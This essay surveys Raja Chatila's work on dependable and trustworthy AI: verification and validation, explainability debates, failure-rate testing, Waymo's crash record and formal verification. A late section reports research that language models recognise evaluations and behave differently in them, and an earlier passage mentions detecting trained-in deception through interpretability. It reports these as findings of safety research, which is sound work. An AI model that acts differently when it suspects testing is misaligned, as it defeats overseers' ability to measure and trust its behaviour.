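# Raja Chatila on verification, validation and trustworthy AI

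## Who Raja Chatila is and what engineers mean by a dependable system

Raja Chatila is a French roboticist and professor emeritus of artificial intelligence, robotics and IT ethics at Sorbonne University in Paris. For most of his career he built robots that plan and move without a human driver. Since about 2016 he has also been prominent in debates over the ethics and governance of AI. He thinks an AI system deserves trust only if it meets the standards people already expect of aircraft, power grids and other machinery on which lives depend. The terms engineers use for those standards predate today's AI, and many of them come from the laboratory in Toulouse where Chatila worked for decades.

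### Career

That laboratory is LAAS-CNRS, part of the French national research organisation CNRS. Chatila received his doctorate in Toulouse in 1981 for work on robot navigation, around the time that LAAS was running HILARE, an early mobile robot. His research included SLAM, the problem of getting a robot to map an unfamiliar place while working out its own position on the map, and the control software that turns a goal into movement. He led the laboratory's robotics and AI group from 2000 to 2006, then directed all of LAAS from 2007 to 2010, according to *Raja Chatila*, a profile from the Institute of Intelligent Systems and Robotics (ISIR) in Paris. He directed ISIR from 2014 to 2019 and was president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, part of the international engineers' association IEEE, in 2014 and 2015. He also formerly directed SMART, a Paris research programme on human-machine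 interaction.

His public roles are harder to date. He sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which has finished its work. OECD's *Raja Chatila*, a 2021 speaker biography, lists him as co-chair of the Responsible AI working group at the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum. Proceedings of the IEEE's *Raja Chatila* now lists him as a past co-chair. He also chaired the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which IEEE launched in April 2016. Several undated biographies still describe him as its current chair, while Better Societies' *Raja Chatila*, also undated, describes him as a former chair.

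### Verification and validation

Suppose a hospital orders a robot to carry medicines between wards. The specification requires it to keep to walking pace and to stop half a metre short of anything its laser scanner detects. The engineers send it towards chairs, trolleys and colleagues, and it stops every time. They also prove, using a mathematical model of the brakes, that it can always stop in time. In its first week at the hospital, the robot drives into a glass door, because most of the laser light went through the pane and the scanner registered no obstacle. The robot did what the specification required, but the people who wrote the specification had forgotten about glass.

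The engineers did verification before delivery, and they did it well. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define verification as checking whether a system has certain given properties. Engineers can do this statically, by inspecting the design, proving theorems about it or working through a model of its behaviour, or dynamically, by running the system and observing it. The paper uses validation to mean checking the specification. Many engineers also use the word for checking whether the finished system serves the real need in the real setting. This wider sense suits the glass door example better, because a committee could read that specification several times without noticing the gap, while an afternoon spent trying the system in the hospital's corridors would have exposed it.

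The collision still counts as a failure of the robot. Avižienis and his co-authors say a service can fail either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. They also distinguish faults, errors and failures, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. A fault is the cause, here the missing line about glass in the specification. An error is a wrong state inside the system, here a map that shows an open doorway where there is a pane. A failure is what the user sees, here the crash. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, so the robot could have worked for years and passed its tests in a building without glass doors, despite the same gap in its specification.

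### Dependability

Engineers' general word for what the hospital wanted is dependability. Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions. The original is "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They define trust as accepted dependence, and they stress that it must be justified, so a system that people merely happen to trust does not qualify. Under the second definition, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A dependable system can therefore still fail sometimes, and somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

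Chatila takes over the first definition in his part of "Trustworthy AI", a chapter by seven authors in the 2021 collection that Braunschweig and Ghallab edited. He lists seven properties under it, which the hospital robot can illustrate:

- Availability: readiness for correct service. The robot works when a nurse calls it.
- Reliability: continuity of correct service. It finishes its round without breaking down halfway.
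- Safety: no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings. It does not knock patients over.
- Confidentiality: no unauthorised disclosure of information. Its camera footage of the wards does not leak.
- Integrity: no improper alteration of the system. A botched update cannot corrupt its map.
- Maintainability: openness to repair and modification. A technician can replace the scanner, or redraw the map after building work.
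- Security: availability to authorised users only, together with confidentiality and with integrity against unauthorised changes. An intruder on the hospital network can neither steer the robot nor read its files.

The seventh attribute combines three of the other six. A designer can't maximize all of them at once because, as Avižienis and his co-authors note, they tend to conflict. If the hospital robot halts at every doubtful reading, for example, it is very safe but not often available.

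Several institutions developed this vocabulary. LAAS can fairly be called one of the main ones, and the person most responsible for its contribution was Jean-Claude Laprie (1944–2010), not Chatila. Laprie founded the laboratory's dependability research in 1975, according to LAAS-CNRS's *Jean-Claude Laprie*, and directed LAAS from 1997 to 2002. The work on definitions began in 1980 with a joint committee of the IEEE Computer Society's committee on fault-tolerant computing and a working group of IFIP, the international federation of computing societies. An outside colleague recalled in the LAAS Newsletter that Laprie and Alain Costes, also of LAAS, were founder members of the IFIP group. Seven position papers followed in 1982, a synthesis in 1985, and in 1992 a book that gave the terms in English, French, German, Italian and Japanese. The next full statement was the 2004 paper. Laprie was its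 only author from LAAS; Algirdas Avižienis was in Lithuania and California, Brian Randell in Newcastle, and Carl Landwehr in Maryland.

The same group sorted the means of achieving dependability into four kinds. Engineers try to prevent faults, to remove those that get in (which includes verification), to tolerate those that remain, and to forecast how many are left and what harm they may do. Because each of these is imperfect, a serious project uses all four.

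Avižienis and his co-authors also give three reasons why nobody can settle by analysis alone whether a system is dependable. Engineers cannot fully check that the situations in their tests represent those the system will meet. For some properties, such as safety in the face of accidental design mistakes, there was no accepted theory of probability on which to base a number. And the specification probably contains faults of its own, "as does any system". Because assessors therefore cannot fully grade a system, they often grade how the team developed it. These limits applied to conventional software in 2004, before learned components had spread through such systems. The behaviour of learned components comes from training on data, not from rules a programmer wrote.

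### Chatila's robots at LAAS

In 2002 Chatila and Laprie chaired the one-day *Workshop on Robotics & Dependability* at DSN, the annual conference on dependable systems and networks. According to the announcement, roboticists had paid little attention to robustness and dependability outside very critical uses such as assisted surgery. Factories could fence their machines off from people, but a robot that helps an old person out of a chair has to touch them, so the organisers put validation, fault tolerance, liability and standards on the programme.

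Chatila's own robots already had a structure that suited such concerns. Rachid Alami, Chatila and three LAAS colleagues described it in 1998 in *An Architecture for Autonomy*, which divides the control software into three levels. The decision level plans and supervises tasks, using a planner called IxTeT that reasons about time. The execution level controls those tasks as they are carried out. The functional level consists of modules that process sensor data and drive the motors. Each level has its own programming tools, which the team could use to check temporal and logical properties of the system's reactive parts, those that respond directly to events. They called this validation, but in the terms used above it is verification, because it compares the software with stated properties without checking whether those properties were the right ones.

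By 2004 the architecture had a checking layer. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, by Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, describes a component called R2C, the request and resource checker, which sits between the decisional software and the modules. The planner produces a plan, and a second program breaks it into simple requests. R2C compares each request with the robot's current state and with a set of conditions that engineers fixed during development, and it rejects any request that violates those conditions. Dependability engineers call such a device a safety bag, and the paper cites a railway signalling system for the idea. A robot with this architecture, Rackham, guided visitors around a space museum in Toulouse.

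With R2C, engineers need not trust the planner completely. Nobody can review the vast number of possible action sequences a planner searches through, but a team can read, debate and test a short list of forbidden combinations. R2C is an early case of runtime monitoring, which means checking a system while it works and blocking or replacing its unsafe actions. It can still fail at the glass door, because a rule against driving forward with an obstacle half a metre ahead does nothing if the robot's own state shows no obstacle. The checker can miss dangers that the sensors don't detect or that the people who wrote its rules left out.

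The 2004 paper mainly distinguished two terms that engineers from different fields used for overlapping ideas. Computing engineers spoke of fault tolerance, while roboticists spoke of robustness, a loose term for which the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, had collected seventeen definitions. Strictly, robustness covers every adverse situation and so includes fault tolerance, but Lussier and colleagues thought it more useful to separate the two by the source of the problem. They defined robustness as correct service despite uncertainties in the environment, such as an unexpected obstacle or a change of lighting that affects the sensors. They defined fault tolerance as correct service despite faults in the robot's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug.

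Faults and uncertain surroundings need different remedies. If the hospital fits a second, identical laser scanner, the robot can keep working when the first breaks down, but it will still hit the glass door because both scanners miss the pane. For uncertain surroundings, the paper recommends combining different kinds of sensor, such as a camera, a laser and a bumper for detecting obstacles. It also recommends statistical methods for handling uncertain readings, and planners that can repair a plan or start a new one when the world turns out differently. For faults, it lists timers that detect when a critical program has stopped responding, limits on values such as the robot's speed, separate processors for critical functions, and a retreat to a safe state. According to the paper, the boundary between faults and uncertain surroundings is sometimes hard to draw in practice, especially for sensors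 and other input devices.

The paper characterises decision procedures by three properties. A procedure is sound if its conclusions are true under the system's assumptions, complete if it will eventually reach every true conclusion, and tractable if the time and memory it needs grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Tractability is often unachievable, so designers sometimes give up soundness or completeness for speed. The paper notes in passing that engineers can usually establish soundness and completeness for planners that search through possible states or solve sets of constraints, but not for neural networks. This was a small exception in 2004, because the authors treated learning as an optional extra that "does not make decisions" and only builds models for other parts of the robot to use. A follow-up, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, turned to the dependability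 problems of the decision software as a whole. By 2018, when Chatila gave a keynote on the ethics of autonomous systems, neural networks had become central to the field, and he was writing in *Ethics in Action* of applications built on "opaque deep learning programs that are prone to bias".

### The IEEE initiative

That keynote dates from his years leading the IEEE initiative, which aimed to bring ethical aspects of human well-being into the design of systems whose makers might not otherwise consider them. Chatila and John C. Havens, the initiative's executive director, wrote about it in "The IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems", a chapter in *Robotics and Well-Being* (Aldinhas Ferreira, Silva Sequeira and colleagues, 2019). Chatila's technical case is in the LAAS papers and his part of "Trustworthy AI".

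The initiative's main product was a long IEEE report, *Ethically Aligned Design*, whose first edition appeared in 2019. More than a thousand people from six continents took part, according to the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, and the report carries a notice that its views are those of its authors and not necessarily IEEE's. Chatila chaired the initiative, but that does not mean he holds every view in the report. Of its eight general principles, the most relevant to testing is effectiveness, under which those who create and operate autonomous systems should provide evidence that the systems work and are fit for their purpose. Showing fitness for purpose requires validation, so passing tests against a specification would not be enough. The principle is not binding by itself, and IEEE set up standards and a certification programme alongside the report.

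## Chatila's argument that AI must be dependable and explainable

Chatila described what that evidence would have to show in "Technical Trust", a passage of little more than a page in his part of the 2021 chapter "Trustworthy AI". Katharina Morik, a computer scientist in Dortmund, wrote the part on why AI systems are hard to understand, and Fosca Giannotti, of the research council CNR in Pisa, wrote the part on explanation. The chapter's firmest demands for explainability are therefore Giannotti's, and Chatila's position differs slightly.

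### The argument of "Technical Trust"

Chatila wrote the passage as continuous prose. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. People trust a technology, whether a toaster or an airliner, when they are convinced that it will deliver the expected service safely and will do nothing they were not warned of. (Empirical)
2. Computer systems whose decisions affect people must deserve that trust, so they must be dependable. (Normative)
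3. Engineers already have methods for making critical systems dependable, including verification and validation, and they use them in aviation and in the control of electricity networks. (Empirical)
4. Developers of learning-based AI have largely ignored or played down those methods. (Empirical)
5. These systems contain millions of parameters with no explicit causal relation to the results. Nobody can explain the results, even when they are accurate, and some are completely wrong. (Empirical)
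6. The lack of explanations reduces people's trust. (Empirical)
7. People can therefore technically trust an AI system only once it reaches "a high and provable level of technical robustness and safety". (Normative)

Chatila's argument depends mostly on its second step. The first step describes only what wins people's trust, and a good advertisement can win trust for a bad product. In the second, Chatila turns to what people ought to trust, using the engineers' definition of dependability, which requires that trust be justified.

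The fifth step means that a person can't read the connection between a trained network's parameters and its results. The parameters do cause the results in the ordinary sense, since the computer multiplies and adds them, and anyone with the same file could repeat the sums. In the checker that Chatila's colleagues built for their robots, an engineer could point to the condition that had blocked a request, but a trained network usually has no single number that stands for "glass door".

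The conclusion requires robustness and safety but doesn't mention explanations, so the purpose of the fifth and sixth steps is unclear. Chatila may mean that people want explanations before they will trust a system, but this fact about their attitudes wouldn't show that they are right. He may instead mean that engineers need explanations to find out whether a system is robust. This is a better argument, but it makes explanation a means of establishing robustness, and some other means might do as well. Giannotti doesn't allow for alternatives to explanation. She writes that explainability must be guaranteed, and that nobody should adopt predictive tools that lack it.

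### Who needs an explanation

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, define an explainable AI as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. Chatila was one of the survey's twelve authors. The audience matters because a formula that a statistician easily understands may mean nothing to a patient.

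Giannotti lists what different people would ask. Engineers want to know whether the system is working as designed. A person affected by a decision asks whether it was fair, whether they can contest it, and what they could do differently to get a better result. A regulator asks whether the system complies with the rules. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot had a learned component for spotting obstacles in camera images. An explanation might show that it recognises trolleys mainly by their shadows, and the engineers would then know to test it under the dim lights of the night shift. A heat map of the camera image might satisfy the engineers but be useless to the regulator or to a person affected by a decision.

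Morik is more doubtful about how much people can understand. A user who reads that a recommendation is based on "similar" customers will think of shared interests or personality, but the system has compared perhaps a thousand weighted features by the angle between two vectors. She also points out that people used and trusted their smartphones right away without knowing how they worked. For people who must choose a system, she proposes labels like the care labels on clothes, with tested guarantees about error, fairness, robustness and running costs. These labels would give buyers grounds for trust without explaining any particular result.

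The survey also allows for this. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, any explainable model should be trustworthy, but a trustworthy model need not be explainable. Chatila co-authored the survey, which appeared two years before "Technical Trust".

### Explaining a black box or building a readable model

To get an explanation, developers can either build a model that people can read or train an opaque one and explain it afterwards (post-hoc explanation).

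Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish three degrees of readability. A person could work through the most readable models' whole calculation in their head. A short list of rules qualifies, but a list of thousands does not, however simple each rule is. At the second degree, a person can understand each input, parameter and calculation separately. The weakest degree requires only that mathematical analysis can establish how the model will behave. They accept that more readable models often perform worse, which is why developers so often choose an opaque model and explain it later.

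Post-hoc methods include pictures, worked examples, scores for the importance of each input, and simplified copies of the whole model. Local explanations are less ambitious because they cover only cases close to the one in question. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) illustrates LIME, a well-known local method, with a model that predicts flu from a patient's symptoms. Invented numbers can show how LIME works.

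A patient is sneezing, has a headache and feels no fatigue. The black box gives a flu score of 0.80, and anything above 0.50 counts as flu. To find out why, a program changes one symptom at a time and runs the black box again:

| Sneezing | Headache | No fatigue | Flu score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.80 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.60 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.90 |

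It then fits a simple formula to the answers, counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0:

score = 0.30 + 0.40 × sneezing + 0.20 × headache − 0.10 × no fatigue

Sneezing contributed most to the prediction, the headache contributed half as much, and the lack of fatigue counted slightly against flu. (The real method uses many random variations and gives more weight to the closest ones, so the fit is rarely this neat.) The second row also gives a counterfactual explanation, which is that without the sneezing, the score would have fallen to 0.40 and the model would not have predicted flu.

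The formula may fail for a different patient. For someone with no sneezing, headache or fatigue, it gives 0.20, while the black box might return 0.02. The formula also describes the model, not the disease, so it doesn't show that a drug that stops sneezing cures flu.

Durán and Pozzi raise the more general difficulty that the formula is itself a model, and someone has to show that it represents the black box accurately. If they use a third model to show this, that model needs the same check. With LIME, anyone can check the formula by comparing its scores with the black box's on nearby cases. Checking is much harder when the explanation is supposed to describe what happens inside the black box. A readable model avoids the problem because it is its own explanation.

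### The case for performance without explanation

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medical AI doesn't need to be explainable if careful tests show that it is accurate. He gave the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium, which has steadied patients' moods for half a century for reasons that are still uncertain.

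London argues from the state of medical knowledge. A randomised trial can show that a treatment works even when its mechanism is poorly understood, and a convincing mechanism can be false. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, but trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong. A hospital that chooses the less accurate of two models because its doctors can understand it will miss some diagnoses for the sake of a kind of understanding that has often proved unreliable in medicine. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss of accuracy.

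London wants hospitals to have evidence that a system is accurate. He thinks regulators should restrict each system to the tasks on which it has proved accurate. In his view, developers should test it on several data sets and then in trials against current care, and someone should keep auditing it once it is in use. Engineers call much of this validation, so London and Chatila are closer than their conclusions suggest.

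Chatila could first reply that London's argument depends on how little anyone knows about the human body. London himself contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the relevant causes and can use them to justify a design. Chatila compares AI to aircraft and power networks, whose designs experts can justify in the same way.

The second comes from one of London's examples. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risks than other people. The prediction was correct, but only because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who could do without intensive care might have killed some of them. London concludes that developers must be clear about which question their data can answer. Chatila could agree, and add that an accuracy score would have counted these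 predictions as successes. Someone had to examine what the model had learned to see the danger, and the researchers then preferred a more transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. As with the robot and the glass door, the system met a specification that was wrong.

London's argument is strong against Giannotti's rule that nobody should adopt a predictive tool that can't explain its predictions. It is weaker against Chatila's seventh step, which a system could in principle satisfy without explaining anything. London and Chatila still differ over the word "provable", because a trial gives statistical evidence and Chatila seems to want something stricter.

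Juan Manuel Durán and others have developed a position close to London's into a general theory called computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it produces scientifically valid results more often than not. Evidence of this includes verification and validation, sound scientific practice, and open debate among experts. Durán and Pozzi acknowledge as a weakness that a diagnostic system that is usually right still counts as reliable even if it tells a cancer patient they are healthy. "More often than not" would also be far too low a standard for an aircraft, so Chatila would have to insist on a much higher threshold.

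In medicine, a 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, takes a middle position. It finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI that lacks explanations. This distinction is relevant to Chatila's field, robotics, where machines often act autonomously.

### How faithful explanations are

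When Chatila wrote "Technical Trust", an explanation usually meant something like the flu formula. Language models can now also explain their answers in fluent sentences. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but it can sound sensible without being faithful.

Asking a model contradictory questions can expose unfaithful reasoning. For example, it can be asked whether the first of two rivers is longer than the second, and then whether the second is longer than the first. If it answers yes both times, with a different argument each time, it can't be reporting one consistent comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before they answer are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. Results from one task may not apply to another, since earlier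 work reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) suggests that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and type of reasoning.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers had some models predict how other models would behave, with and without those models' explanations. The explanations improved accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that even imperfect explanations can carry information, though they left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

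It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models by asking how an input would have to change for their prediction to change, then making that change to see whether it did. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. That can't continue for long, since about eight doublings would take the rate from 0 to 100%. In the tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, weak models explained themselves poorly, but size made little difference above a modest level of ability.

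Researchers also dispute whether such tests measure the right thing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no special access to how it reached that answer. The paper adds that existing tests assume a stability that language models lack. The same model can respond differently to the same input, and removing a comma can change its answer. A failed test may therefore result from this instability and provide little evidence about the explanation.

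### How far the black box has opened

Other researchers, working in mechanistic interpretability, study a model's internal workings and ignore what it writes about itself. If they succeeded completely, Chatila's fifth step would be false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what this research has achieved.

By mid-2024 researchers could extract features, internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, from models with billions of parameters. They have traced some of the circuits that carry out particular tasks, and they can sometimes change a model's behaviour by intervening on its internal states. They have also used those states to detect deceptive behaviour deliberately trained into a model. An engineer would value that last result most, because examining the model's internal states revealed a fault that standard tests had missed.

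However, Barez and colleagues write that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, though one could still exist in the other 70%. In practice, nobody can reliably measure the share they have examined. Many methods also analyze a simpler substitute network that imitates the original but may produce the same outputs through different computations. Training one kind of substitute for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, and according to the survey, doing this for the largest models is not feasible.

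Explanations of very small networks have also needed revision. In 2023, researchers proposed an explanation of how networks trained on group theory, a branch of algebra, did their calculations. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. Since this happened with a toy problem, confident explanations of large language models deserve some caution.

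So the fifth step still stands, but in a narrower form. Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside a large network, but not yet enough to rule out a dangerous behaviour, which "provable" safety would require. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state exactly what they examined and combine their findings with tests and, where possible, formal verification. They also say the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

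### Can machines take ethical decisions?

At the end of "Technical Trust", Chatila argues that automated cars and autonomous weapons cannot make ethical decisions, although some people have suggested that they could. He says ethics rests on human dignity and on the capacity to deliberate and to act freely and intentionally. A digital computer only manipulates symbols, and it chooses among possibilities that programmers have fixed, directly or through training. Its actions can have ethical consequences even though it has not made an ethical decision. He concludes that nobody should delegate a decision to a machine if the decision requires ethical deliberation and has critical consequences.

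Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thinks an ethical dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, not simply a puzzle with the same solution for everyone in the same situation. If so, a designer who works out the solution in advance has misunderstood the problem.

A serious objection is that refusing to delegate isn't always possible. Suppose an automated car can no longer avoid a collision and must hit either a wall, which would injure its passenger, or a cyclist. No human has time to deliberate, so the software's response will determine who is hurt, even if it has no rule for such cases.

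Chatila addressed this problem with Evans, de Moura and colleagues in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They propose that every road user has a claim on the car's behaviour, which is stronger the worse that person's injuries would be. Designers may also give weight to other things, such as the passenger's expectation that the car will protect them. The car estimates the likely harms and responds to the strongest claim.

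The paper's text is mostly consistent with what Chatila wrote a year later, although its title seems to contradict it. Evans and colleagues say that the car applies the moral principle its designers chose, rather than weighing principles against one another, and that it needs no free will or intentions to do so. On this account, the designers make the ethical decision months or years before the crash.

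This saves the claim that machines can't make ethical decisions, but it weakens the rule against delegating such decisions to them. If a car that selects whom to hit is merely applying a principle, the same could be said of a weapon that selects whom to shoot, and Chatila lists autonomous weapons among his concerns. To keep the rule, he would need to say how much a designer can settle in advance and still leave enough deliberation for the moment of action.

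### Trust and reliance

Some philosophers object to the idea of trustworthy AI. Thomas Metzinger, who sat with Chatila on the European Commission's expert group, called it "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy.

The objection rests on a distinction between trust and reliance. Durán and Pozzi describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different philosophers identify as goodwill, commitment or moral responsibility. For example, someone whose lamp fails is disappointed, but someone whose friend gives away their secret feels betrayed and can demand an apology. An AI system has no goodwill and can't owe anyone an apology. Mark Ryan therefore suggests that people say "reliable AI" instead. Joanna Bryson worries, more practically, that companies will try to escape blame for what they built by talking of trusting the machine.

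Others defend the phrase. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues say that trust is reliance without monitoring. On their account, a hospital relies on the robot while a nurse watches it, and trusts the robot once the nurse stops watching. Critics reply that people rely on many things without checking them, such as lamps, so a lack of monitoring doesn't distinguish trust from reliance. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to AI systems, but it is doubtful that such minimal agents could bear responsibility. Philip Nickel thinks that a doctor who hands part of a decision to an AI system is entitled to expect it to work as it should, and that the people who built it are obliged to make it do so.

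Most of this leaves Chatila's argument intact. The engineers' definition of trust, accepted dependence, never included goodwill, and his technical trust is what these philosophers would call well-founded reliance. His seven steps work equally well with "rely on" in place of "trust". The exception is the requirement, in the first step, that a technology do nothing people were not warned of. A customer who discovers that a toaster has been recording conversations has grounds to complain that the manufacturer was dishonest. In her part of the 2021 chapter, Virginia Dignum makes the general point that the people and organisations around an AI system can be trustworthy or responsible, but the artefact cannot. Chatila partly allows for this by treating governance, as well as technical properties, as a condition of trust.

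Nickel's version fits Chatila's argument best because it makes the builders answerable for the machine's performance. Durán and Pozzi point out a difficulty for any view that shifts trust onto the builders, who can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. The builders can promise that it will work as it should only if they can find out beforehand whether it will.

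## What testing and proof can show about a learned component

To predict how a learned component will behave, builders can run it many times and count the failures, or try to prove properties of it mathematically. Testing is far more common, and simple algebra is enough to work out how much it can establish.

### Counting failures

Suppose the hospital robot makes n trips without hitting anything. Let p be the unknown chance of a collision on any one trip, and assume that the trips are independent and that p never changes. The chance of n clean trips in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make such a run very unlikely, so engineers look for the value of p at which it would happen only 5% of the time:

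(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean trips, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the robot collides on at most one trip in a hundred, but no number of clean trips would let them say that it never collides.

Under the rule, demonstrating a very low failure rate takes a great deal of testing. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with ten thousand machines running continuously.

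In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to be tested to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, a single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

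All these figures depend on the assumption that nothing changes. Lorenzo Strigini, who defends the RAND calculation in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes this assumption as "invariance in a system and the way it is used". A software update violates it, so strictly, a robot with a retrained obstacle detector is a new robot, and its count of clean trips restarts at zero. Its engineers may have good reasons to think the old record still counts for something, but those reasons have to come from outside the formula. They are also harder to defend after retraining than after an ordinary repair, because retraining can change every parameter at once.

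Rare events are a problem even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of roadworks once in a million miles. In 275 million clean miles it has met them about 275 times, so the 3/n rule shows only that it mishandles them no more than about 1% of the time. This hardly matters while such roadworks are so rare. If the company sends its cars to roads where these roadworks are a hundred times more common, the cars could mishandle them up to 109 times per 100 million miles and still be consistent with the old record.

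### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, now has far more evidence than any developer had when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

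Luck can't explain a reduction as large as the 82% Waymo reports. Waymo counts 841 fewer injury crashes, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), which implies about 185 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. A count of 185 could vary by chance by roughly 14% either way, so even if Waymo had been lucky, the true reduction would be near 80%. The bigger uncertainty is in the estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets.

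The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. If Waymo moved half its Phoenix cars to San Francisco, its average advantage would probably shrink, even though the cars would be no worse.

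Waymo's total is very close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't establish whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. RAND's figure applies only if nobody dies, and Waymo's 95% figure combines deaths with serious injuries. At the national rate, about three people would die in 270 million miles of human driving, and the difference between three deaths and one could easily be chance.

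On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo had paused freeway rides after similar incidents in May, made corrections and gradually resumed from late July, so the corrections had not worked well enough.

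According to Waymo, the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't add to its count of injury crashes. A company could have an excellent crash record while its cars kept driving into closures. The incidents also show why the cars' miles aren't independent trials. Three cars, presumably running much the same software, made the same mistake in the same place, and many more might have done the same. The incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because people also drive into closures and a comparison would need a rate for each.

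The injury record is good evidence that Waymo's service hurt fewer people than human drivers would have on the same roads. It is weaker evidence about the learned components in today's cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles constantly change, so many of the miles belong to earlier versions. He also pointed out that remote staff can step in when a car has trouble, and the record includes their work.

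### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike an obstacle detector, a language model can often tell when it is being tested, or at least considers the possibility. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

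A model that considers whether it is being evaluated may still behave normally. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

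In that study, the tests made the models look less safe than they were. If a model behaved better because it guessed the purpose of a test, the test would make it look safer than it was, which is a more dangerous error. The 3/n rule can't correct for either error, because it assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. Running more trials of the same kind won't help if a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested.

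### What a robustness proof covers

Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at Manchester, wrote the part on verification in the 2021 chapter "Trustworthy AI", from Braunschweig and Ghallab's collection. He says that testers try only a small subset of the possible scenarios, and with a complex autonomous system they often can't measure how small that subset is. Formal verification aims to cover every scenario, but it takes a lot of design work and computing time, and engineers usually have to simplify a real situation before they can prove anything about it.

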